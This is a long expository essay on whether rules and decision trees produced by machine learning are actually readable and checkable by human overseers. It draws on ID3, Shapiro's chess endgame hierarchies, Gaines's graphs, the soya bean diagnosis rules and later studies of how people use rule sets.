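# The interpretability of learned rule systems and the limits of human checking

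## What a learned rule system is and what it means to check one

A learned rule system is a set of if-then rules, a decision tree or a program that a machine produced from examples or by search. According to Shapiro's thesis *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983), the first program to generate rules automatically from examples was the Concept Learning System of Hunt, Marin and Stone, published in 1966. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva note in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) that rule-based models are now common even where a wrong decision does serious harm. Much of their appeal is that people can read a rule and readily infer that somebody can check it. This inference is unsafe, because chess experts in the early 1980s encountered machine-made rules that were correct but that they could not read.

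An overseer is anyone responsible for judging a system's decisions. A system is scrutable if an overseer has enough time and knowledge to find out why it makes the decisions it does. Whether learned rules are scrutable therefore depends on the overseer and on how the rules fit together.

### Rules, lists, sets and trees

A rule system describes each case by its features, which are single properties such as a person's income or the position of a king on a chessboard. A rule pairs a condition on those features with an outcome. The condition is usually a set of tests joined by "and", and the rule fires on any case that passes all of them. A default rule, which has no condition, supplies the outcome when no other rule fires.

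A single rule is easy to follow, but combining several is harder. Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, give three rules for forecasting flight delays. The chance of a delay is 0.72 in winter snow, 0.35 for departures from a large hub between 17:00 and 21:00, and 0.68 when the incoming aircraft is late and has under 40 minutes to turn round. For any other flight, it is 0.15. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December in falling snow meets both the snow and evening conditions, which give very different probabilities.

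In an ordered rule list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction, so with the snow rule on top the flight gets 0.72. The evening rule then covers evening departures from large hubs except those in winter snow, an exception that is not printed in the rule. The fortieth rule in such a list has thirty-nine exceptions of this kind. An unordered rule set has no printed sequence, but a program must still resolve conflicts between rules, and many do so by ranking the competing rules on a score such as accuracy. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that this ranking is also an order, and one that is harder to trace because the printed rules do not show it. They propose keeping both rules as printed and estimating the chance of delay from all the flights that meet either condition.

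Conflicts are also hard to spot by eye. In an example from Siala and colleagues, one rule assigns class 1 to cases with a salary, a size other than 140, an age over 10, the colour blue and a weight over 80. Another assigns class 0 to cases with a size over 120 and a weight under 85. A blue, salaried case of size 130 and weight 82 satisfies both rules, even though they look unrelated. The age condition is also redundant, because the example's background facts limit salaries to people aged 18 and over. Siala and colleagues ran widely used rule-learning tools and found that the tools produce rule sets with conflicts or redundant conditions like these.

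The rules in a decision tree can't conflict, because each case follows exactly one path through the tree. A case starts at the root, where the tree tests one feature, then follows the branch for its value to the next test, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the outcome. Each path from root to leaf amounts to a rule.

### How ID3 builds a tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, the classic program for learning such trees. Quinlan developed it after Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, challenged him to find rules for a chess endgame. Shapiro's thesis has a much smaller example, deciding whether to use an umbrella. The features are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether one is sheltered, and whether one is already soaked. There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible cases, and the answer is "use" in just one of them, when the weather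 is wet and one is neither sheltered nor already soaked.

ID3 needs a measure of how mixed a collection of cases is. Let C be the collection, p the number of its cases in one class (here "use") and n the number in the other. The information needed to settle the class of a case from C, its entropy, is

I(p, n) = − [p/(p+n)] log₂ [p/(p+n)] − [n/(p+n)] log₂ [n/(p+n)]

where log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, a class with no cases contributes zero, and the unit is the bit. The entropy is 0 when all the cases share a class and 1 when they divide evenly. Quinlan's own example, 14 Saturday mornings of which 9 suit some activity and 5 do not, comes to 0.940.

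Suppose a feature A has v values. Testing it divides C into v smaller collections, and the i-th of these has pᵢ cases of the first class and nᵢ of the second. The entropy that remains on average, E(A), and the information that the test gains are

E(A) = Σ [(pᵢ + nᵢ)/(p + n)] I(pᵢ, nᵢ), summed over i = 1 to v

gain(A) = I(p, n) − E(A)

ID3 tests the feature with the largest gain. With each of the 12 umbrella cases counted once, it proceeds as follows.

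1. The cases do not all share a class, so the tree needs a test. One is "use" and eleven are "don't use", which gives an entropy of I(1, 11) = 0.414 bits.
2. ID3 computes the gain of every feature:

| Feature | Use : don't use, by branch | E(A) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather | wet 1:3, dry 0:4, blustery 0:4 | 0.270 | 0.143 |
| sheltered | no 1:5, yes 0:6 | 0.325 | 0.089 |
| soaked | no 1:5, yes 0:6 | 0.325 | 0.089 |

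3. Weather gains most and goes at the root. The dry and blustery branches contain only "don't use", so each becomes a leaf.
4. The four wet cases are still mixed, with an entropy of 0.811 bits, and ID3 repeats the procedure on them alone. Sheltered and soaked now tie at a gain of 0.311. Shapiro's tree has sheltered next, and the sheltered branch becomes a leaf.
5. Two cases remain, wet and unsheltered, one of each class. Testing soaked separates them, and the tree is complete.

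For large collections of examples, ID3 repeats this procedure. It builds a tree from a random subset, runs the tree on the rest, adds some of the examples the tree gets wrong to the subset, and builds again. Quinlan reports correct trees after a few rounds for up to 30,000 examples with up to 50 features.

The umbrella tree tests shelter before soaking only because the two features tied and one had to go first. One of its five paths runs "wet, not sheltered, soaked: don't use", although being soaked is enough. "Soaked" is therefore a sufficient reason for the decision, a set of feature values that fixes it whatever the other features are, and the path's other two conditions are unnecessary. Siala and colleagues cite a proof that there is no general limit to how many unnecessary conditions a tree's paths can contain.

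The tree is certain to be right only because the examples cover every possible case. Rules that a program generalises from a partial set are what Shapiro calls "a type of informed conjecture", and a new case may refute them. Information gain also does not measure what specialists find relevant. It tends to favour features with many values, and in a medical problem that Quinlan describes, it picked the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over features that the specialists thought more relevant. He adds that experts who see such trees for their own field often recognise little in them.

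### Rules from experts, rules from examples, and weights

The rules of an expert system look much the same on paper but have a different origin. An expert system is a program that does a specialist's work and explains its decisions on demand. In the 1970s and 1980s, a knowledge engineer wrote its rules by interviewing the specialist. This was slow, and Shapiro counts one working rule per day as adequate progress. He attributes the slowness to the nature of expertise. A company that hires someone to interpret spectra pays him for the interpretations, not for explaining how he reaches them, which he may be unable to do. Specialists can supply good examples, though, and a program like ID3 turns those into rules.

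A hand-written rule has an author who can be asked to explain it. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, a medical expert system that advised on antibiotics, once labelled his printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows". He later thought that an accurate label would have described them as representations of what three named doctors knew. But the rules don't include the doctors' reasons. MYCIN's rule advising against tetracycline for young children is easy to read, but a reader can't understand the reason for it without already knowing that the drug stains growing teeth. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey's report, argues more generally that the support for such associations lies in a deeper model of the disease, which the rules leave out. A learned rule is derived from a set of examples using a measure of information, so there is no doctor who can supply the missing reasons.

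Shapiro cites Ryszard Michalski's work on soya bean diseases, in which learned rules diagnosed more accurately than rules from plant pathologists. Experts could follow the learned rules and check them in their heads. Shapiro calls the rules' transparency reasonable, although not ideal.

A neural network's weights are not rules of this kind. A weight is a number that scales a signal on its way from one unit of the network to another. It has no condition that a case could meet or fail and no outcome of its own, and a typical answer depends on a great many weights at once, so nobody can check whether a single weight is true. Training a network also tunes the numbers in a structure that people fixed beforehand, whereas ID3 builds the structure. Quinlan and Shapiro both distinguish tuning parameters from learning rules for this reason. A person with enough patience could carry out a network's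 arithmetic by hand, but it has no intermediate statements that would mean something to that person.

### Four meanings of "understandable"

People who call a rule system understandable may mean that they can read each rule, or that they can check the whole system by hand, applying it to any given case and reaching its answer. They may mean that someone can explain why the rules work. For example, an umbrella keeps rain off, so it is no use under a roof or to a person who is already drenched. Or they may mean that people perform better after studying the rules. The umbrella tree would fail this last test, if only because people already know when to use an umbrella.

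Larger systems can have some of these properties without the others. The tetracycline rule is readable and easy to apply, but a layman cannot say why it works. Ten thousand equally plain rules would not be checkable by hand. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise observes that a very large number of simple rules prevents a person from working out the decision by thought alone.

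Michie treated intelligibility to the user as a separate aim of machine learning as early as 1982, in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*. In 1988 he proposed three criteria, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues restate in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion adds that it must state what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that it must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would from studying the data alone. The strong criterion is much weaker than the ultra-strong one, since even an opaque tree with thousands of leaves is symbolic. But the ultra-strong criterion concerns only performance and does not require anyone to know why the rules work. To make it testable, Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility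 as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again. Trials of this kind followed.

Shapiro calls a representation "brain-compatible" if a person can both understand it and check it by applying it mentally to any example. He remarks that some programs of his day failed the first requirement and almost all failed the second.

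The most cited vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which separates three notions of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take a case and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the learning procedure, for example when one can prove that training will converge to a single solution. Simulatability is close to being checkable by hand, and decomposability is close to the readability of each rule. Algorithmic transparency matches none of the four meanings, since a person can know exactly how ID3 works and still be unable to follow the tree it produces. Later writers have also changed what the term means; *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* applies it to the steps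 by which a finished model reaches its output.

Lipton also notes that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it, so a person may be able to follow any one case through a tree that is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. Lipton therefore denies that rules and trees are interpretable by nature, and holds that an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps its trees simulatable by limiting their depth, but a two-way tree only ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves.

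It seems a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranges the three notions as levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. Anyone can run a three-line tree whose features are the column codes of an anonymous data file, but the tree is not decomposable by Lipton's definition, because its inputs mean nothing to the reader. It is not very scrutable either, since the reader can find out that column 17 decided the case but not what column 17 represents.

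### Who has to understand, and what

Whether a rule system is scrutable therefore depends on the overseer. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as interpretable only for a particular recipient. For a human recipient, it requires that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it does to the person, that those concepts alone determine the output, and that the reasoning stay within what the person can manage. A rule with a thousand conditions could meet the first two requirements but would still be useless to a human reader.

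A developer, who builds and repairs the system, has to trace a wrong answer to the rule and the examples behind it, and to predict what else changing that rule will affect. In an ordered list, that prediction requires knowing every rule below the one being changed.

The user acts on single decisions and needs the reasons for the case at hand and some sense of when to overrule the system. Shapiro thought that a professional who cannot follow a system's reasoning will refuse to use it or will override it at the wrong moment. He retells the story of the Hoogovens steel mill, where output fell abruptly in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. The operators did not fully understand how it worked and stepped in only when things were plainly going wrong, by which time the mill was producing less than plants under traditional control. Explanations may not solve this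 problem. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expect experts and laymen to accept a system more readily if it can explain its actions, but a user can accept advice without checking it.

Managers decide whether to use a system, on which cases, and who may overrule it. They rarely need to read the rules, but they do need to know which kinds of cases the system gets wrong. This matters because, as Lipton argues, if a system fails on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping a person in charge of it, however well it performs on average.

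An auditor judges the system from outside and must establish that it follows its written rules and that no forbidden feature, such as race, affects a decision directly or through a proxy. Accuracy figures offer little assurance on that second point, as Lipton observes of programs that predict reoffending. An auditor's findings must also be open to challenge. Lipton argues that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false, and if the decision can be changed when they are.

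## Chess endgame rules that experts could not read

The belief that overseers can check learned rules by reading them rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. A person can read each rule.
2. A person who can read every part of a system can read the whole.
3. The rules are in terms that people in the field already know.

If all three premises hold for every learned rule system, then such systems are inherently scrutable. A single correct system that specialists cannot read would show that at least one premise is false.

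Luke Muehlhauser summarised the view behind this argument in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. He presents the view as common but has reservations about it. He quotes Nusser, who counted rule systems and decision trees among the methods known to be easy to interpret, and neural networks among those that are hard. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky held that a programmer can inspect a learner based on decision trees much more easily than a complicated neural network, so an auditor might discover why the decision-tree learner made its judgements. Galliers argued in 1988 that people can examine a theory written as logical axioms and find out whether its parts are consistent.

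People usually write such axioms by hand, so Galliers's point applies to learned rules only if their origin makes no difference. MIRI's post gives some reason to doubt this. It quotes Melanie Mitchell on genetic programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection. These programs are often long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to the working part, which can be almost impossible to find by hand. Muehlhauser also asks whether an advantage in transparency at 200 rules would remain at 100,000. The chess trees of the early 1980s were much smaller, and experts already had trouble with them.

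### Quinlan's rook and knight tree

In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) describes a challenge he had set using the endgame of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to decide whether the knight's side was lost in two ply, where a ply is one move by one player. A position is lost in two ply if, whatever the knight's side plays, the rook's side can capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move. A master sees within seconds whether a position is lost in this way. Quinlan then tackled the three-ply version, in which the rook's side moves first and needs a move that leads to such a position. Masters can take half a minute over that, and in Michie's experience they occasionally get it wrong.

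Quinlan worked out 49 features and gave ID3 a training set of 715 cases. ID3 produced a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 computer. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write for the same task, which had taken him months, and it ran five times as fast. But a chess master who saw the tree could not make sense of any part of it, which Michie describes as "just a total blackout". Gaines, in *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, quotes a 1991 foreword in which Quinlan agrees with Michie that such a structure does not qualify as knowledge.

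The master could presumably have followed any one path, but he could not see what the tree as a whole had to do with chess. The case is therefore evidence mainly against the premise that a whole is readable if its parts are. The evidence is rather thin, though, because Michie does not name the master or say how long he studied the tree and what he was trying to do with it. Nor does Michie report how familiar the 49 features were to a chess player, so the vocabulary may have been part of the trouble. He adds that his laboratory repeatedly found the same opacity with other chess material, and that industrial associates found it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards.

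A rule system much smaller than the one with 177 nodes can also be hard to read. Shapiro mentions a table of 48 rules that D. Beal made in 1977 for the endgame of king and pawn against king. The rules were correct and very fast, but people who inspected them found them completely opaque.

### Shapiro's hierarchy of concepts

Shapiro wanted to make such rules readable. His harder test problem was king and pawn against king and rook, with the white pawn on a7 and White to move. The pawn is one step from becoming a queen, so White wins unless Black can delay the promotion and benefit from the delay. There are 209,718 legal positions, and White wins 129,825 of them. The chess books Shapiro consulted did not discuss this endgame, and the masters he asked thought nobody could ever write complete rules for it.

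His method, structured induction, has four steps:

1. The expert names the properties that matter most to the decision.
2. A programmer codes those that are simple enough, and each becomes a feature. The expert breaks each of the others down in the same way as the original problem, until the programmer can code everything at the bottom.
3. Starting from the bottom, the expert supplies example positions for one subproblem at a time. ID3 builds a tree from them, and the expert adds examples until the tree seems right.
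4. The finished tree gets a name and serves as a single feature in the tree above it.

The names produced in the last step stand for intermediate concepts. An intermediate concept is a named notion built from simpler features and used in other rules, such as "there is a simple delay to White's queening the pawn". Shapiro allowed no more than seven features in a tree, and he tried to keep the code for each feature to one screen. He ended with nine trees on four levels, with 108 nodes in all. The top tree asks five questions in a fixed order, and each question either settles a position or passes it on to the next:

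| Question | Result if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White capture the black rook safely? | won | 21,391 |
| Is there a simple delay to White's queening the pawn? | not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the queening square? | not won | 36,081 |
| Is the white king in stalemate? | not won | 48 |
| Is there a good threat of a delayed skewer? | not won | 101 |
| (no to all five) | won | 108,434 |

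In a skewer, the rook checks the king, and when the king steps aside, the rook takes the new queen behind it. In a delayed skewer, another check first forces the king onto the line where it can be skewered. The tree for "simple delay" tests for five kinds of delay, such as the white king being in check or standing on the square the pawn needs. A chess player can follow all this without seeing any code.

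For comparison, Shapiro removed the hierarchy and gave ID3 the features from every level at once. The 50 unstructured trees he generated all classify every legal position correctly and average 95.6 nodes, slightly fewer than the hierarchy. If people can read the hierarchy but not these trees, the remaining explanation is how the tests are grouped and whether the groups have names, since the trees are just as accurate, no larger on average and built from the same features. This is better evidence than Quinlan's tree against the premise that readable parts make a readable whole, if the difference in readability is real.

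The hierarchy also reduced the number of training examples ID3 needed from about 170 to 61. When Shapiro trained 66 unstructured trees on the 61 examples alone, the trees averaged 154 nodes and classified 72.1% of positions correctly. Calling every position "won" would be correct for 62%. He used entropy to estimate the hierarchy's contribution. Learning whether White wins a random position provides 0.959 bits of information. The 66 trees supplied 0.151 bits on average, so he attributed the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the expert's structure. Shapiro acknowledges that this estimate may be too high, because ID3 may perform worse when given many features at once.

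The unstructured trees used on average 15.5% less computing than the readable hierarchy, measured as memory multiplied by processing time. Shapiro thought readability might be worth the extra computing. The hierarchy was hardly at a disadvantage in his simpler test problem, king and pawn against king, where only 36 of the 128 unstructured trees he generated used less computing than it did.

### Errors that survived in readable rules

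Three people built the first version of the rook and pawn rules, Shapiro and two members of a graduate class at the University of Illinois. None was a strong player. They corrected the rules until they could detect no more mistakes. Danny Kopec, a US national master and former Scottish champion, then supplied batches of about ninety positions with the aim of breaking the rules, and brought 23 faults to light. Nobody could count the remaining errors at the time, because the complete table of correct results for the endgame was not ready until after the fourth stage. Shapiro then scored the saved versions against it:

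| Stage | Examples so far | Positions wrong, of 209,718 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

The first version was over 99% correct after four weeks of work, and the remaining stages took another six weeks. Once the table was available, Shapiro removed the last 15 errors in under two hours.

Three people who knew every rule in the system and had stopped finding fault with it were still wrong about roughly one position in 109. Kopec found some of the faults by trying positions, and comparison with the table revealed the rest. Readable rules seem to have helped more with repairing errors than with noticing them. However, the rules did help to check the table, which had listed one stalemate as a win for White.

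Some correct answers also came with odd reasons. Shapiro had provided a feature for checkmate, but ID3 left it out of the top tree because other features already covered those positions. In one position where White is checkmated, the rules give "not won" because the white king is standing on the queening square and delays the pawn. An overseer could trace exactly how the program reached this decision, but a chess player would still call the reason wrong. Shapiro regarded this as a defect and proposed that experts should be able to impose conditions on the rules, such as requiring the checkmate test to appear.

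A reader can see another oddity only by comparing two trees. The tree for "white king in check" tests whether White can capture the rook safely, but the top tree has already settled all such positions, so the test never affects the result. ID3 built the lower tree separately, and within that tree the test does matter. Someone who read only the lower tree would understand every line but overestimate the importance of this test. Even when the concepts have names, a reader cannot understand the whole system by reading each tree separately.

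The premise about familiar terms is also weak in places. One feature, described as "Does a very simple pattern apply", groups together a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check. Shapiro prints its code to show how hard such a feature can be to understand. The features average about fifteen statements of code, so a reader who accepts a "yes" is trusting a programmer's definition of a phrase that sounds like ordinary chess.

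### Who judged the rules readable

Shapiro graded his products for brain-compatibility, which covers whether people could understand them and check them mentally. He rated unstructured trees "poor" when their examples came from a complete table. He rated hierarchies "good" with examples from a table and "excellent" with examples from a human expert. He had not tried unstructured trees with an expert's examples.

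He attributes the gap between the two upper grades, "good" and "excellent", to where the correct answers came from. When they came from a table, he tended to patch a feature to fix a single error, and the features became cumbersome and internally opaque. When they came from an expert, he had to keep each feature close to the expert's own specification, because the expert would have to advise on its failings. This is plausible, but the "good" and "excellent" hierarchies were for different endgames, so the source of the answers may not explain the gap.

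A bigger weakness is that Shapiro was judging his own method when he made the ranking, and he ran no controlled trial in which other people read the rules. His informal evidence is that he began with no knowledge of the rook and pawn endgame and in the later stages found he could discuss it with Kopec on equal terms. But by then he had spent weeks building the rules, which is different from reading them.

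The method spread beyond chess. Michie describes RuleMaster, a commercial tool that supports hierarchies of this kind and is based on a language Stephen Muggleton designed at Edinburgh. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, has thirty modules, each with one decision rule, and its builders used about 140 examples out of nine million possible situations. EARL, which diagnoses faults in large transformers, agreed with its human expert in all 30 test cases. These results concern the quality of the decisions, and Michie reports no test of whether forecasters or engineers could follow the rules.

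### The same endgame in another notation

Brian Gaines, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, returned to Shapiro's problem in 1995. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, he calls the nine trees "fairly difficult to understand" even separately, and incomprehensible once combined. The contrast with "excellent" suggests that the grades depend heavily on who awards them.

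Gaines blamed the notation. Branches of a tree never rejoin, so a condition containing "or" forces the tree to repeat the same tests in several places. He proposed exception directed acyclic graphs, or EDAGs, in which branches can rejoin and a conclusion can have exceptions. A person using one proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the default answer, if the graph has one.
2. Follow every path for as long as its conditions hold.
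3. Whenever a path reaches a node with a new answer, replace the earlier answer on that path.
4. At the end of each path, keep the last answer.

Gaines illustrates the gain on an easier rook and knight problem than the one that gave the 177-node tree. It has 647 cases and seven features. ID3 needs 30 nodes for it and repeats the test of the distance between the black king and the rook on three branches. The equivalent graph has seven nodes and makes that test once. Its content fits into a short description. The knight's side is safe by default. It is lost if the black king, rook and knight stand in line, the rook bears on both the king and the knight, and two conditions on distance hold:

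- the black king is at distance 3 from the knight, or the knight is at distance 1 from the white king;
- the rook is at distance 2 or 3 from the black king, or at distance 1 from the white king.

To compare notations, Gaines defines a complexity score:

complexity = (N + 2E + 2C) / 5

Here N is the number of nodes, E counts the outgoing arrows beyond the first at each node, and C is the number of conditions and conclusions. The 30-node tree scores 33.2, and the graph from Gaines's program scores 6.2. Gaines designed the formula so that the rearrangements he considered simplifications would lower the score. The score therefore isn't independent evidence that people find the graphs easier, and Gaines says that psychological studies are still needed.

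Gaines then turned to the rook and pawn endgame, whose 209,718 positions yield only 3,196 different combinations of feature values. He gave these combinations to his learning program, Induct, without any of Shapiro's intermediate concepts. Gaines reports that the resulting graph was small and that its upper part largely matched a graph he had derived from the expert's hierarchy. The match was looser for some of the rare positions. Working from Shapiro's later book, Gaines counts 122 nodes in the original hierarchy, against 108 in the thesis.

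This weakens Shapiro's conclusion that readable rules for a complex problem require an expert's hierarchy. But Induct started from features that had taken people weeks to develop. Gaines points out that these features still contained the expert's knowledge, and Shapiro doubted that anyone could have found an adequate set without first working through the structured version.

The tree and the graph for the easier problem give the same answers from the same features, which is important for the argument about inherent scrutability. If only one of them is readable, then readability depends on how the rules are written, not just on whether their parts are readable. This offers overseers some reassurance, because a machine may be able to find a clearer equivalent of an opaque tree. However, Beal's 48 rules show that a smaller equivalent is not necessarily clearer.

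### Soya bean diseases, the favourable case

The soya bean study is the best early example of learned rules that a specialist could use. Michie reports that the researchers had 307 diagnosed cases covering 19 diseases, with each case described by 35 features that had two to seven possible values. A machine derived one set of rules from these cases, and the researchers drew up another by interviewing Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in the crop. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were 83% accurate and the machine's were over 99% accurate, misdiagnosing only one plant. Jacobsen worked on his rules until they reached 93%, then gave them up and adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

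Michie credits these percentages to Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning*. Michalski and Chilausky published a further comparison in 1980. Its abstract, which a bibliographic record lists as Chilausky (1999), also reports an advantage for the induced rules. The researchers' own abstract therefore supports the direction of the result, but the exact percentages given here come from Michie's retelling. Recalculating them from public data would take some care because the public files differ from the 1980 paper. *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a message from someone who had trouble with those files, discusses the differences.

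Jacobsen preferred the machine's rules even though he had his own to defend, which in one respect makes his decision better evidence than Shapiro's ranking. But he was a co-author of the 1976 paper, and a pathologist might adopt rules for their accuracy without understanding all of them. Shapiro's judgement that experts could follow the rules still counts in their favour, though he limits it to problems of that complexity.

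All three premises seem to hold for the soya bean rules. A likely reason is that plant pathologists already had a vocabulary for describing a sick plant, whereas the chess researchers had to invent many of their features before a program could learn anything. The soya bean rules show that a machine can produce rules that a specialist can read and is willing to use, but the chess trees are strong evidence that rule learners don't naturally produce such rules.

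## What makes a set of rules hard for people to follow

Shapiro graded the readability of his own rules and ran no trial with other readers. Later researchers have run such trials, measuring how quickly and accurately people use a set of rules. The rule sets are small, usually ten lines or fewer, so the researchers can change one property at a time and see how it affects speed and accuracy.

### Extra lines and new concepts

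Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested decision sets, which are unordered sets of rules. They wrote the rules by hand and made them about imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. In one domain the rules gave meals that would satisfy an alien, and in the other they gave drugs for its symptoms. Each participant did three tasks:

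- simulation: work out what the system would recommend for this alien;
- verification: decide whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules;
- counterfactual: decide whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

Separate experiments varied the length of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome), the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), and how often the alien's features recurred in the rules. Each intermediate concept either had a name and its own line or was written out in full inside the rules. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study in the series, includes a named concept. One line defines "windy" as "checking the news" or "coughing", and later rules can then use that word.

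Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They kept between 52 and 70 per experiment, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. For those who remained, they estimated how much each change added to the time for a correct answer:

| Change to the decision set | Clinical domain | Recipe domain |
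|---|---|---|
| Concepts named on separate lines, not written out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more term in each outcome | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the alien's features | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |

One new concept delayed readers about as much as five or six extra lines, although the comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments. Concepts had statistically clear effects in both domains, length in only one, and repetition in neither. The paper's text gives the recipe domain as the one where length had a clear effect, but its p-values point to the clinical domain.

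Naming concepts slowed readers down, which surprised the team. They had expected names to speed readers up by replacing long clauses, according to their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people may prefer reading one long line to two short ones. Shapiro's hierarchies of named concepts may avoid this problem, because chess players already know what a skewer is, whereas the word "windy" gives readers no information about coughing. A name might also be worth learning if many rules used it. Lage and colleagues propose testing both possibilities.

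None of these kinds of complexity had a clear effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants spent more time on anything difficult instead of making more mistakes. The experiments therefore provide evidence of what slows readers down, but little evidence of which properties of a rule set mislead them.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiment on length, the odds of a correct answer were lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions, by about 76% in the clinical domain and 82% in the recipe domain. This matters to auditors, who are asking a counterfactual question when they ask whether a person of another race would have received the same decision.

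*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) also found, in a study with 340 participants and 27,600 trials, that people were worse at changing a feature to alter a neural network's decision than at predicting the decision. The networks were small and judged wine or mushrooms from six features. Participants saw a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, as a decision tree, a list of weights or both. They predicted less accurately when they had to remember the tree than when they could read it, but having to remember the weights did not lower their accuracy. An overseer who studies a tree once and then supervises from memory may therefore know it less well than he thinks. The weights helped more with wine, where the features had roughly additive effects, and the tree helped more with mushrooms, where they did not.

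### Rules that people could use but not discover

Following a rule is a different skill from finding it. In a second experiment in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton and colleagues gave 43 cognitive science students an invented chemistry problem. The students saw which substances turned into which others under two reactions, q1 and q2, and ten test results, each showing whether a pair of substances was "exothermic". The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if the first substance leads to the second in two steps, with either reaction at each step. This rule has the same structure as the grandparent relation, with the two reactions in place of "mother" and "father".

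Twenty-two students had to find the rule themselves, and one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on new questions. They then saw four rules that a learning program had derived from the same test results, and their average rose to 5.24. Practice probably does not explain much of this rise, because a separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower.

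Muggleton and colleagues present this as the first demonstration of a program that meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. It is good evidence that a machine can give people a rule they would not have found themselves. However, the rules were only four lines long, and the students already knew Prolog, the programming language they were written in. After seeing the complete rules, the students still failed to answer between a quarter and two fifths of the questions correctly.

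The first experiment, with 78 students, concerned the names in a program. Some learning programs can invent a predicate, meaning they define a new relation and use it in other rules. The machine gives this intermediate concept a meaningless label such as "p1". The students answered seven questions on each of four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Half the programs included an invented predicate that meant "parent". Some students saw "mother" and "father" in the rules, and others saw "q1" and "q2".

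Familiar words gave higher average scores on all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather (1.55 points). The invented predicate did not help in general. The best case for it was great-grandparent, where it reduced the program from eight rules to three. Even there, it helped only students who saw unfamiliar names and had not yet had to think about what the program meant, and their gain of 1.59 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Compressing a program with an unnamed concept therefore seems to help little until the program is quite repetitive.

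Students who could say what a program meant scored much higher. On the ancestor relation, those who named it correctly averaged 5.75, and those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. But asking students to name the relation before the questions did not generally raise their scores, so naming may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it. Some students in a pilot study wrote ordinary names beside the predicates without being asked, which suggests they found this useful.

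The ancestor relation also shows that length is a poor guide to difficulty. Without the invented predicate, its program has four rules, as many as the program for grandparent, yet 50 of the 78 students recognised grandparent and only 32 recognised ancestor. The definition of ancestor is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself, so the reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly and keep track of each step. However, the ancestor problem always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the difference.

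### Explanations that made players worse

Studying a machine's rules can also leave people less accurate than studying the examples alone. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) measures this as an explanatory effect, which is the accuracy of people who study the machine's explanation minus the accuracy of people who learn without it. The effect is negative when the explanation does harm.

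They proposed that an explanation helps only within a "cognitive window" with two bounds. The first concerns learning the rules. A person who learns a rule is, on this account, searching through the rules that could be true, and when there are too many for working memory, the explanation does harm. The number of candidates for a program of n rules is at most

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

where m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p the number of predicates available and j the largest number of conditions in a template. In their experiment m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. The formula then gives 1,024 candidates for two rules, about a million for four and 34 billion for seven.

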